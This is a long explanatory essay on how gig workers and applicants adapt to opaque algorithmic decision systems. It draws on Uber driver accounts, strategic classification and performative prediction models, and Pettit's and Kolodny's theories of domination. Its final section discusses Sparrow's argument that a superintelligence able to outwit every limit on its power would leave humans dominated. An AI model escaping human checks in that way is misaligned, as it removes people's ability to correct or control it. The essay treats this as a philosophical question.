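# How people adapt their planning and behaviour when an AI system controls outcomes they depend on

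## Dependence on an AI system that decides

AI systems now make or shape many decisions that a manager, recruiter or teacher used to make. They screen job applications, set pay, assign tasks, rank sellers and flag essays as machine-written. People whose income, job or grade depends on such a decision have reason to adapt to it, and researchers in sociology, economics, psychology and philosophy have studied how they do. Much of the evidence concerns drivers, couriers and freelancers, who find work through an app and may rarely deal with a human boss.

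Vladimir has driven for Uber in London since 2016. When he started, he could work out exactly what a trip would earn him by putting its mileage and time into Excel. Uber has since replaced its published rate with dynamic pay, in which an algorithm sets the pay for each job. Now, he says, "No one knows." He accepts about 18 per cent of the jobs the app offers him, works seven days a week, fills his phone with screenshots of fares he thinks are wrong, and plans to quit within four months. His account is one of eleven that Sharp collected in *The human price of dynamic pay* for the Trades Union Congress, the UK's federation of trade unions, which campaigns against dynamic pay. Eleven accounts cannot show how common such experiences are, but they show how many of these effects can occur together in one person's working life.

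Vladimir may be reacting to an AI system, to a rule he cannot see, or to falling pay from a company he finds hard to leave. He might have taken the same screenshots and worked the same long weeks under a human dispatcher who cut fares and refused to explain the cuts. The wider question is how people change their plans, feelings and conduct when an AI system controls outcomes they depend on, and in particular whether they learn to predict its decisions and act in ways it rewards.

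Uber's arrangement is a case of algorithmic management, in which software assigns, schedules, monitors, pays or evaluates workers, wholly or partly in place of a manager. The software need not include AI. A program that multiplies miles by a fixed rate also counts, so a worker's complaint about "the algorithm" may not be about AI. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD study of over 6,000 firms in six countries, uses a similar definition and found the tools already common in most of those countries.

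### Dependence, opacity and accountability

Outcome dependence means that a person's results (pay, a job, a grade, access to a service) turn on another party's decisions. It comes in degrees. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that A's dependence on B rises with A's stake in the goals that B controls, and falls as A finds it easier to reach those goals elsewhere. Emerson then equated power with the other side's dependence:

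P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Two drivers can therefore use the same app under the same rules and depend on it to different degrees. Someone with savings and a second job can ignore a bad week. Vladimir took out loans when he believed his income was stable, which left him with more at stake. In Emerson's scheme, the cost of switching to other work also affects dependence.

Researchers also distinguish task dependence, which is needing another party's contribution to reach a goal, from evaluation dependence, which is being subject to that party's judgement. Drivers depend on the app in both ways, since they need it to find them passengers and believe it tracks their ratings and refusals.

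A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot find out how it decides or when its rules change, and it can be opaque in some respects but not others. Uber used to base fares on per-mile and per-minute rates, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. Under its later "upfront" fares, drivers see a price for the trip in advance but not how it was calculated. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), a company spokesperson listed some of the factors, including base fares, estimated trip length and demand at the destination, but did not answer questions about how the algorithm calculates a fare. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup that the secrecy was the real problem, "because it makes it impossible to verify."

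In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy from opacity caused by technical illiteracy and by the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. These need different remedies. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but it would not help a driver who cannot read code, and it might not help an engineer much if the model is too complicated to follow.

Accountability exists when someone must give reasons for a decision and others can make them correct it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes this as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens states that transparency is not enough for accountability, because a body can publish information without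 any particular forum scrutinising it.

Opacity and accountability can therefore vary separately. A housing office might publish its points formula, with so many points per child and per year of waiting, but let nobody challenge a total. An applicant could then forecast the result exactly but could not get a mistake corrected. A lender might instead keep its credit score secret but give any rejected applicant a hearing before an official who can overturn the decision. That applicant could not forecast the decision but could contest it. There are real cases of this second sort. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, an appeal for drivers to join a lawsuit, cites an earlier challenge to "robo-firing" (dismissal by automated decision) that succeeded in 2023.

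In practice, opacity weakens an appeal. When Vladimir asks Uber to review a fare, the reply is always that it "matches the time and distance", even when he sends screenshots. Zara, a driver in the Midlands whose pay dropped between acceptance and payment, says Uber asked her for pictures to prove the original price. Both could complain, but on Bovens's definition Uber was not very accountable to either of them, since nobody had to justify the figure and their complaints had no consequences. A driver who does not know how Uber calculates fares will also struggle to show that one is wrong.

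### Five responses

Reactivity occurs when people change their behaviour because they know someone is measuring or evaluating them. Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* used the idea to study how media rankings changed law schools. Unlike a school, which can read a ranking's criteria and work on them, a driver facing a hidden rule has to guess what it is. This guess is a folk theory, a user's informal account of how a system works, built without access to its rules.

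Folk theories can conflict, giving people reasons to act differently. A food courier in Sharp's collection believes that the app learns the lowest pay each person will take: "if you keep accepting £3…it will always come to you with £3." A courier who believes this has reason to refuse low-paying orders. Mehmet, an Uber driver in London, suspects that the system caps his earnings, because he makes about the same whether he works more or less. If he is right, it makes sense to go home early. Either belief could explain how the worker behaves, though neither is evidence of how the software works.

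The later evidence bears on five responses to a system of this kind.

One way people adapt is by learning to predict the system, which means understanding its rules well enough to plan around them. Vladimir's spreadsheet predicted the old fares perfectly. People can predict a system without trying to influence it, as farmers do with the weather.

People who try to please the system do what they believe it rewards, or avoid what they believe it punishes, in the hope of better treatment. Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2020), in *Pacifying the Algorithm*, analysed 12,294 comments from an online community of freelancers and found what they call anticipatory compliance. Freelancers undervalued their work and kept their emotions in check to stay on the platform. Some of the rules they followed were their own assumptions.

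Gaming means changing what the system measures without changing what the measure is meant to capture. A courier scored on acceptance rate could accept every order and cancel the bad ones. The Rideshare Guy's *How You Can Thrive in the Era of Dynamic Pricing*, an advice article for drivers, starts from the folk theory that Uber studies what each driver will tolerate. It tells drivers to "be unpredictable" by changing their hours, switching zones and skipping some high-paying periods. The advice aims to keep a driver's willingness to work for low pay from showing in the record, without changing that willingness.

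People can also restrict their own activity. Some freelancers in *Pacifying the Algorithm* contacted fewer clients and tried to stay "under the radar". Unlike someone trying to please the system, a person who does this gives up opportunities in order to limit their exposure and expects no reward.

The remaining response is to leave or resist. Vladimir plans to leave. Others go to court. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that Worker Info Exchange International has filed a case in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. Workers can also resist inside the app. Ferrari and Graham (2021) write that manipulation, subversion and disruption by platform workers produce "fissures", moments when algorithms do not govern as intended. Some of this behaviour would count here as gaming, and the line between gaming and resistance is not sharp.

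Emerson's theory gives a reason to expect several of these responses. It describes four ways the weaker party can rebalance a relationship: caring less about the goal, finding alternatives, giving the stronger party status, and joining with others. Leaving and collective lawsuits fit this list easily, but giving status is hard to apply to software. It works between people because the stronger party comes to value the esteem and so to depend on whoever supplies it. Pricing software can't value esteem, so a driver who does what an algorithm rewards may get a better offer but gains no power over it. Emerson also describes a process that leaves the imbalance unchanged, in which people revise their values until compliance hurts less. Mehmet, who used to go out to earn a set amount and now says he is "leaving it to fate", may be doing some of that.

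### Why the responses look alike

A platform records acceptances, refusals and hours online, but the same behaviour can reflect several different responses to the algorithm. Khurram, another London driver, accepts nearly every job. He fears a penalty from the algorithm, which would make his behaviour an attempt to please it. He also reasons that "if I won't accept it, someone else will", which is ordinary competition for scarce work and would apply equally if a human dispatcher read out the jobs over a radio. Vladimir refuses four offers in five, which could mean that he forecasts a loss on those trips, is trying to train the system to offer more, or is protesting. His own account supports the first explanation, since he weighs each offer against petrol, delays and the drive to the pick-up.

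Workers may also only appear to comply. *Algorithmic control and gig workers' facades of conformity*, a study of workers on a Chinese food-delivery platform, links algorithmic control to stress that workers experience as an obstacle, and links that stress to a show of agreement. *Covert Resistance Against Algorithmic Control on Online Labor Platforms* is about resistance that workers hide. Some of what workers do may have no effect. In *Invisible cages*, a dissertation on an online labour market, Rahman (2019) coined the term "superstitious reactivity" for the behaviour of people who could never verify whether their actions had contributed to their success.

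A researcher needs more than a record of what people do. Prediction is the easiest to test, because the researcher can ask people for forecasts before the system decides and then score them. Their confidence is not a substitute for this test, because a superstitious freelancer may be confident too. Attempts to please the system rest on a belief that it registers the behaviour, so they should fade once people are convinced that it does not. Detecting gaming requires a separate measure of the underlying quality, to see whether only the score went up. To identify restriction, the researcher has to know what the person does on other platforms and outside them, because otherwise a cautious freelancer will look the same as one who is busy elsewhere. Resistance is partly a matter of motive, and there is little alternative to asking people about their motives, preferably where the platform cannot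 monitor the answers.

These tests concern what people believe, which may not be true. Uber's spokesperson told San Francisco Public Press that drivers "aren't punished for turning down trips". If that is true, Khurram isn't protecting his income by accepting bad jobs to avoid a penalty. He is still trying to please the system, though, because his behaviour depends on whether he believes the company.

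### The system and the organisation behind it

When drivers complain, Uber often points to the algorithm, to which Khurram responds, "You're still controlling that system." The company's published research supports his point on surge pricing, the practice of raising fares and pay when demand exceeds the supply of drivers. *Driver Surge Pricing* sets out the theory that informed a redesign of Uber's surge payments. The usual method multiplied the ordinary fare during a surge. The paper's model shows that this is not "incentive compatible", meaning that drivers can earn more by turning down some trips than by accepting every one. Uber's newer mechanism adds a sum to the fare instead. People at the company wanted to give drivers less reason to turn down trips, and they looked for a formula that would do so.

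Much of what looks like adaptation to an AI system may therefore be adaptation to a company's aims, which the company could also pursue through human dispatchers. But the company may not understand every decision the system makes for it. Managers in the OECD survey reported unclear accountability and trouble following the logic of their tools. Such a manager may be unable to explain a decision to a worker who asks about it.

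### Three comparisons

The cleanest way to compare responses to AI and human decision-makers is to give two groups identical decisions under identical rules, telling one group that a person decided and the other that an AI did. Any difference in how the groups respond then comes from what they think about the decider. This effect is much harder to isolate outside the laboratory. A firm that replaces a dispatcher with an app usually also changes how fast decisions are made, how closely employees are monitored and how easily they can argue back, so an employee who becomes more cautious afterwards may be reacting to any of these changes.

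Comparing an opaque system with a transparent one, while the decider stays the same, shows how not knowing the rule affects people. Vladimir's career contains a rough version of this comparison, since Uber set his fares both before and after the change. But his pay fell as it became harder for him to calculate, and he attributes his longer hours to the lower pay: "I always compensated the cuts from Uber with more time." This kind of comparison also cannot show that AI matters, because a human boss's decisions can be just as hard to understand. To find out whether opacity is worse when it comes from an AI, a study has to test an open and a hidden rule with both AI and human deciders.

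*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) drew on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observation on a freelance platform with an opaque rating algorithm. Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others cut back their activity. Their response varied with how much they relied on the platform for work, how well they were doing there, and whether their score had recently dropped. This fits Emerson's idea that dependence shapes conduct, but the freelancers' level of dependence was not randomly assigned. Those who relied most on the platform may also have had less in savings, or skills that sold less well elsewhere, and these differences could have affected their response. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random, though a bonus of a few pounds matters much less to people than the income they need for rent.

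## Formal models of people responding to a decision rule

With a formal model, a theorist can compare two people who differ only in how much they have at stake and work out what each would do, which a field study cannot do. Most of this work belongs to strategic classification, the formal study of people who change the information a decision rule uses in order to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set up the model that most later papers build on. It opens with the example of a school that could select students by the number of books in their family's home, because that number predicts success at school. Books are cheap, so parents who learn of the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

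The model is a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each person on the basis of features x, such as a test score or a credit history. Each person then picks new features x′, at a cost c(x, x′), to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

which is the value of the decision minus the cost of moving. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person moves only if some acceptable x′ costs less than 2 to reach. Someone whom the rule already accepts stays put, and so does someone too far away. The institution anticipates all this when it chooses f. It wants its verdicts to match the truth about people as they were before they moved.

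The value of acceptance, measured against a person's next best option, corresponds roughly to dependence in Emerson's sense.

This model treats the truth about each person as fixed, so it counts every change they make as gaming. It cannot represent a pupil who responds to an entrance exam by learning the subject, but later models can. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) treats a change to a feature that causes the outcome as real improvement, and a change to any other feature as gaming. For example, paying off debts out of higher earnings may make a borrower more likely to repay the next loan, but opening a spare credit card to look less stretched does not.

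People choose among these responses based partly on how much effort each takes. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they can manipulate their features with little effort but no guarantee of success, improve with more effort and be sure of acceptance, or do nothing. People just below the cutoff choose to manipulate, even though they would need to improve the least to be accepted.

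### A hidden cutoff

Suppose a score of 75 passes, each extra point takes 1 unit of effort, and passing is worth 10 units. Someone at 70 puts in 5 units of effort to pass and ends up 5 units better off. Someone at 60 would need 15 units, which is more than passing is worth, so they don't try.

If the institution hides the cutoff, and people think it equally likely to lie anywhere from 65 to 85, the person at 70 believes they already have a one-in-four chance of getting the prize. Each further point, up to 85, adds 1/20 to that chance and so adds 1/20 of the prize to the expected gain. With a prize of 10, each point adds 0.5 units but costs 1, so the person makes no effort. With a prize of 30, each point adds 1.5 units, so the person climbs to 85.

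| Value of passing | Person at 70 knows the cutoff is 75 | Person at 70 thinks it lies between 65 and 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Climbs to 75 and passes | Stays at 70 and fails |
| 30 | Climbs to 75 and passes | Climbs to 85 and passes, with 10 points wasted |

Hiding the rule can thus make the less dependent person give up and the more dependent one do more than necessary. Rahman's freelancers also reacted in opposite ways, though they were considering more than a prize and a cost.

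The numbers are invented, but *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for people who believe a cutoff is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range. If the range is too wide relative to the value of the prize, nobody changes their score. If it is narrow enough, everyone for whom the prize is worth the effort of reaching the top of the range raises their score to that point.

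People behave in this all-or-nothing way because they think every cutoff in the range is equally likely and because each point costs the same. If they instead thought 75 was the most likely cutoff, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 65 and 85, the person with a prize of 30 would stop at about 82, because the last few points would add too little to their chances. People could also stop partway if each point cost more than the one before. The example also assumes that people value a one-in-twenty chance of the prize at exactly a twentieth of the prize, and that they face the rule only once.

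If a rumour convinced people that the cutoff lay between 71 and 79, even the person with a prize of 10 would start climbing and go to 79.

### Whether secrecy helps the institution

Institutions often argue that hiding their rules prevents people from gaming them, but Hardt and colleagues thought this argument weak, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Later models give different results on whether secrecy helps the institution, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what people believe.

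Cohen and colleagues give an example in which leaving people unsure of the cutoff greatly helps the institution. Scores run evenly from 0 to 2, people at 1.9 or above are qualified, and the cutoff is 2. Passing is worth 1, and raising a score by one unit takes effort equal in value to 1. If people know the cutoff, everyone above 1 climbs to 2, and 45 per cent of the population passes without being qualified. But suppose people think there is a 90 per cent chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2. Unqualified people within reach of 1.8 climb to it and stop, because a further 10 per cent chance of passing isn't worth another 0.2 of effort. Only those who began above 1.9 find it worth going on to 2, so the institution makes no mistakes, which is a perfect result by the paper's measure. Yet everyone who started between 0.9 and 1.8, again 45 per cent of the population,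 has made an effort and gained nothing from it.

Qualified people are generally less likely to be wrongly rejected when the decision rule is public. In the same kind of one-score setting, Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the exact cutoff keeps the share of qualified people who are wrongly rejected as low as any policy can.

An institution's decisions can become less accurate when people have to infer its rule from what happened to others. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) used 20,222 loan records from the peer-to-peer lending platform Prosper to compute how each borrower would alter features such as card utilisation after seeing the results of only a sample of other borrowers. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points even when each borrower had seen 4,096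 cases. With the smallest samples, the lender rejected roughly half the creditworthy borrowers it would have approved under an open rule.

Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to follow individual borrowers through the simulation. One would have been approved without changing her details, but she changed them because most of her neighbours in the network had been turned down. Another in much the same position changed hers and lost the loan as a result. A third would have gained from making the change she needed, but wrongly concluded that it wasn't worth making and did nothing. The loans and friendships are real, but the borrowers' reactions were calculated, not observed.

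People may also study old rules, as university applicants study earlier years' cutoffs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) assumes that people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each older rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by as much as 1/(1 − γ) in some cases, or tenfold if γ is 0.9. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often secrecy backfires.

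### Raising the bar

An institution can leave its rule open and make it stricter instead. In the earlier example, suppose that people who start at 75 or above are the qualified ones. With an open cutoff of 75 and a prize of 10, everyone who starts above 65 passes. If the institution raises the cutoff to 85, the prize is no longer large enough for anyone who starts below 75 to gain by reaching it. But people who were already qualified must now raise their scores to pass, by five points if they started at 80 and by nine if they started at 76.

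Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a decision rule as the average cost to qualified people of getting the rule to accept them. They prove that, under broad assumptions about costs, an institution that replaces the cutoff that ignores gaming with a more accurate one also increases this burden.

The burden can fall unevenly. If each point costs some people 2 and the prize is worth 10, a qualified person at 78 won't try to reach 85, because the seven points would cost 14. Milli and colleagues show that a higher cutoff widens the gap in burden between two groups when the same change costs one group more. Under a further condition on costs, it also widens the gap when the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. They found such a difference in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, where Black borrowers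 who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Their calculations use an assumed cost of raising a score. They also doubt that people respond optimally, and suggest that an institution might raise its cutoff gradually as people learn how the rule works.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative when it changes the behaviour it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which can prompt drastic public health measures that make the forecast look wrong. A prediction can also make itself come true. If a delivery company predicts that a courier will work for £3 and therefore offers only £3 jobs, its records will show the courier working for £3.

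*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which someone fits a model to data and then changes the data by using the model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced two standards for judging the result. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining would not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better once people had reacted to whichever model was used.

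In the test-score example, the stable cutoff differs from the optimal one. Suppose there are equal numbers of people at every score, and the institution starts with an open cutoff of 75. It finds a crowd at exactly 75, nearly all of them unqualified people who raised their scores, so it raises the cutoff by a point. The crowd re-forms at 76. This continues until the cutoff reaches about 80, where the crowd consists of people who started between 70 and 80. Half of them are qualified, so turning the whole crowd away would create as many mistakes as it prevented, and the institution stops there. An institution that planned for people's reactions would go straight to the optimal cutoff of 85, which would leave qualified applicants worse off than a cutoff of 80.

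Strategic classification derives people's reactions from what they want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction instead assumes that people's features shift smoothly as the model changes. Performative prediction can therefore cover people who react out of habit or fear, though it doesn't explain why they do. The smoothness assumption is also restrictive, because in the hidden-cutoff example a slightly narrower range of beliefs can take a person from no effort to full effort.

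### The ratchet effect

In the basic model, people take the rule as given. But someone who deals with the same company every day may also act now to change the terms they get later. Revealing that they can do more, or will accept less, makes those terms worse, so they can benefit from holding back. Economists call one version of this problem the ratchet effect, and often illustrate it with Soviet factories, which could expect a higher quota the next year if they beat the current one.

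Suppose a courier would do a job for as little as £4. The company knows only that the courier's minimum is either £4 or £7, and it offers £5. If the courier accepts, they gain £1 today, but the company learns that their minimum is £4 and offers £4 from then on. If they refuse, they lose the £1, but the company may conclude that it has to pay £7. The courier would then earn £3 above their minimum on every later job, so one such job would more than make up for the lost £1.

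The tactic of refusing low offers works only if the company tracks individual couriers and needs this one. If other couriers take the £5 job, as the London driver Khurram expects of other drivers, the company may do without the one who refused. A company that expected the tactic would also stop treating a refusal as proof that the courier has a high minimum. The courier must also be able to go without that day's money, so refusing is hardest for those who depend on it most. The Rideshare Guy's advice to "be unpredictable" assumes a ratchet, in which platforms cut offers to people who accept low ones, but testing whether they do so requires pay records.

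### Repeated adaptation and imitation

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and loan applicants who keep adjusting to one another. Strategies that earn more than average spread through each group, much as if people copied whatever seemed to work. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Creditworthy applicants can leave their applications alone or pay to strengthen them. Applicants who are not creditworthy can fake their details cheaply or pay more to improve.

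In the baseline case, half the applicants were creditworthy and moderate lenders could not detect faking. From every starting point tested, all the lenders became strict, all the creditworthy applicants paid to strengthen their applications, and everyone else faked. The social burden that Milli and colleagues describe can therefore arise without any lender planning for it. The faking is less informative, because strict lenders reject fakers anyway and the simplified model doesn't let uncreditworthy applicants do nothing. According to the paper's appendix, they would do nothing if they could.

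In one version of the model, moderate lenders could spot fakes, and 96 per cent of starting points led to moderate lenders and honest improvement, with no extra burden on people who already qualified. In another version, strict lenders told rejected applicants how to qualify, and some runs repeated a cycle in which lenders relaxed their standards, faking spread, lenders tightened their standards and applicants went back to improving.

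Faster retraining could hurt lenders. In Couto and colleagues' model, with 85 per cent of applicants creditworthy, making lenders adapt five times as fast raised the share of starting points that ended with lenders accepting fakers from 30 to 52 per cent. They note that an earlier model found lower risks for both sides when the decision-maker updated faster, so the effect of speed remains unsettled.

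People who copy others don't need to understand the rule. Couto and colleagues describe earlier work by Barsotti and others in which strategic behaviour harmed classification less the more people relied on imitation. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) combines imitation of peers with a concern for fairness between individuals in strategic classification. In *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, Naggita (2026) studies which role models to reveal so that as many people as possible copy good ones. In the Prosper simulation, a borrower whose friends had all failed learned the wrong lesson from them, which suggests why the choice of role models matters.

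### What the models leave out

The expression f(x′) − c(x, x′) has no term for anxiety. When the cutoff is hidden and the prize is 10, the person at 70 in the model stays there and accepts the risk of rejection. A real applicant might lose sleep, raise their score for peace of mind or avoid applying. Researchers could add a penalty for not knowing the cutoff, but they would have to measure it independently, because a model with a freely adjustable penalty could fit almost any behaviour.

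Mistaken beliefs are easier to include. Cohen and colleagues allow people to be uncertain about the rule, but assume that they give the true rule some chance of being correct. People who hold a folk theory may give it none. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the standard assumption of perfect information and allows for people who spend effort changing their features in the wrong direction. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) adds people with behavioural biases and firms that may not know about those biases. Such models can show what follows from a wrong belief, but are less useful for explaining where it came from, which for a courier might be an online forum or one bad week.

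These models leave out the wish to be liked. They assume that people please a decision-maker only to get the decision they want, so the effort stops if that decision is no longer on offer. However, an employee may go on being agreeable to a former boss whose good opinion still matters to them. The models also leave out who is deciding. They predict that people will treat an AI system and a human manager identically if the rule, the effort and expense of responding to it, and people's beliefs about it are the same.

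## Why unchecked power is thought to breed deference

If an institution accepts everyone and people are sure it always will, the formal models predict that nobody will change their behaviour. The institution could start rejecting people tomorrow, but the models give no weight to a power that nobody expects it to use. Philosophers in the republican tradition think that such a power matters anyway. The tradition goes back to ancient Rome, where a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave. It defines domination as being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it.

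In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026), the tradition's leading contemporary theorist, starts from the idea of interference. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Attaching a penalty to an option can count as replacing it. For instance, if a delivery platform gave worse jobs to couriers who turned down an order, it would have replaced the option of refusing without penalty with the option of refusing and getting worse jobs.

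An agent dominates a person's choice if it can interfere with that choice more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who has the power to fire an employee for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets the employee say anything at election time. Pettit says the employee has latitude but not liberty, because the employer could still fire the employee for the same words after a change of mood.

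Pettit argues that people can object to a power over them even if it is never used, because it exists now, unlike a power that someone might gain later. An employee whose boss can fire them at will is already under such a power. An employee with a secure contract might come under one if, say, a new owner bought the firm and found a way out of the contracts, but should worry about this only as much as it is likely. The first employee has a similar worry about losing the job, but also has a complaint about the boss's power, which stands however unlikely the boss is to use it.

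Some domination is too minor to matter much, but Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it threatens a person's basic liberties. These are the choices someone needs to flourish in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what contracts to enter. People have enough protection if they pass his "eyeball test", meaning they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The protection doesn't have to be absolute. Trivial penalties may not matter, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism can restrain a rich neighbour as well as a law can.

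### Having a reason to defer

The eyeball test concerns whether domination gives people a reason to defer, not whether they do. Pettit calls the connection between domination and people's feelings about it "contingent" and describes several ways it can fail. Someone may learn only afterwards that another person had power over them, a brave person may refuse to defer despite having every reason to, and a timid person may cower before someone who can't hurt them.

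People may also defer to someone because they want that person's affection or patronage, a motive unrelated to the person's power to interfere with them. A courier who accepts poor orders in the hope of earning better ones is seeking patronage. Pettit's theory gives a reason only for the deference of a courier who accepts them for fear of suspension, because that courier is responding to a power to interfere.

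Pettit thinks that domination is likely to become obvious to everyone involved, and then to motivate the fear or deference it provides a reason for. This is a psychological claim, and he offers no data for it. Laboratory studies of human subordinates are a better source of evidence.

### Ranking below another person

In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny points out that many complaints about bosses are "bossless", meaning that someone without a boss could have them. Employees dislike a boss who watches their every move, but a self-employed hairdresser works under the client's gaze all day. A boss may order people to do unsafe work, but self-employed people may do the same work because competitors who take fewer precautions would otherwise drive them out of business. Khurram's reason for taking poor Uber jobs, that another driver will take them if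 he doesn't, is also bossless.

Other complaints do seem to arise only when there is a boss. Suppose a boss has equally good business reasons to fire an employee and to keep him, so that either decision would be acceptable. The boss tells him he can stay if he washes the boss's car. This offer gives the employee an option he would not have had if the boss had simply fired him, yet it seems wrong. On Kolodny's account, it is wrong because people have a claim against being set beneath another natural person in a social hierarchy, and the boss is using a position at the firm to make the employee a personal servant.

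On this view, relations of inferiority are ongoing and ranked, and they hold only between individual human beings. They can consist in one person having greater power over another. This need not be a power to interfere with choices. It can include a power to withhold goods or shape someone's surroundings, so it may cover a dispatcher who gives a driver fewer good jobs, even if the driver had no right to them. Relations of inferiority can also consist in one person having greater authority, meaning the ability to give orders that people generally obey. In one of Kolodny's examples of authority, a dispatcher tells drivers exactly where to go and when to arrive, whereas traffic law lets motorists choose their own destinations.

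Kolodny's argument leaves room for some bosses. Power over others is less objectionable when it belongs to an office that exists for impersonal reasons, such as efficient production, and the person who holds the office uses only the discretion those reasons require. Workers are then subject to the office more than to the person in it. A program has no personal interests, so giving it the dispatcher's job might fully separate the two, unless the people who set its aims used it for their own purposes. Automation would not address complaints that workers could have even without a boss, such as low pay.

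### Pettit's reply to Kolodny

Kolodny thinks inferiority explains what republicans object to better than domination does. Pettit replies that the two theories identify different complaints. Both theories start from slavery and caste, but these are wrong in so many ways that they can't show which complaint is fundamental.

Pettit sees deference as a likely result of domination, but as he reads Kolodny's 2023 book, deference would be part of what makes a relationship one of subordination. On that reading, greater power amounts to subordination only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it in a way the weaker party notices, or if the weaker party submits. Submission includes feeling fear, feeling grateful for lenient treatment, and pretending to feel either.

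Pettit thinks that treating subordination as the whole problem has awkward consequences. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On that view, enough goodwill from Torvald would solve the problem even if he kept the power. Nora could also end her subordination by becoming defiant or indifferent, so she would be partly to blame if she didn't. Pettit objects instead to the law that gives Torvald the power. Under his theory, the remedy for a courier who accepts every order out of fear would likewise be a check on the platform, and the courier would not have to be braver.

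Kolodny also objects that Pettit's theory makes domination inescapable. Any large enough group of people could band together against any individual, so everyone would seem to be under the power of countless possible groups. Pettit answers that a group that has not formed is only a possible dominator. He also requires that dominators know about their power, a condition that becomes important for AI. People who don't know they have the means to interfere can't interfere at will. When someone walks into a café full of hostile racists, the customers dominate that person if each knows that the others would back them up.

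### Equals who can kill one another

It is not obvious whether deference comes from being exposed to someone's power or from having less power than they do. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines a lawless town where everyone shoots so well that whoever fires first will almost certainly kill, and nobody avenges or prosecutes a killing. He argues that the townspeople dominate one another even though they are equally powerful.

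MacRae disagrees in *Does domination require unequal power?*, arguing that anyone who calls this domination has to give up much of what theorists usually say about domination. They say, for example, that it denies people equal status, stops them from looking others in the eye, and puts them under objectionable pressure to win the favour of those with power over them.

Yet the townspeople seem to have a strong reason to stay on good terms, since an insult could get them killed. Equals who can destroy one another may therefore also feel pressure to ingratiate themselves, though the flattery would be mutual. MacRae could accept this and say that only one-sided ingratiation is degrading. The case gives researchers a reason to measure exposure to harm and inequality of power separately, because a subordinate may flatter a boss who can hurt them even if they could hurt the boss just as badly. Drivers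 subject to a pricing algorithm face both conditions, because it can hurt them and they can't threaten it in return.

### A friendly superintelligence

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, hope to make it friendly, so that it takes account of human interests. Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory in *Friendly AI will still be our master* to argue that a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree.

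The argument depends on what "superintelligence" means. People who worry about such an AI assume it could outwit any attempt to limit its power. If so, only its own benevolence would protect people from it, and they would be in the position of Pettit's employee at election time.

Sparrow considers two possible solutions. The first is for the AI to consult people and do only what they want. A government does something similar, but citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them, and they could not overthrow this AI. The second is for its designers to guarantee that it never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that it could still harm people if it wanted to, and that only an AI unable to act against human interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build one, and warns that locking in its motives would also lock in any mistakes it makes about what those interests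 are.

Sparrow also predicts that people would have "a strong incentive to pander" to the AI, as cats and dogs work to please their owners. They might live in fear that their luck would run out, and they would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how the AI would respond. In support, he appeals to the experience of people whom someone else can "mess with" at will, including many women and many employees. They know, he writes, what it is to anticipate a powerful person's wishes and avoid their displeasure.

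The prediction that people will pander to a powerful AI also assumes they believe pandering could affect what it does. If they knew its friendliness didn't depend on their behaviour, flattery would gain them nothing, though they would be just as dominated. In Sparrow's account, people pander to reduce the chance that the AI turns against them, so they must doubt that it is friendly or that it will stay friendly. He also treats the eyeball test as showing whether people feel dominated and, if they judge their relationships accurately, whether they are dominated. In Pettit's version, people can fail the test without feeling dominated.

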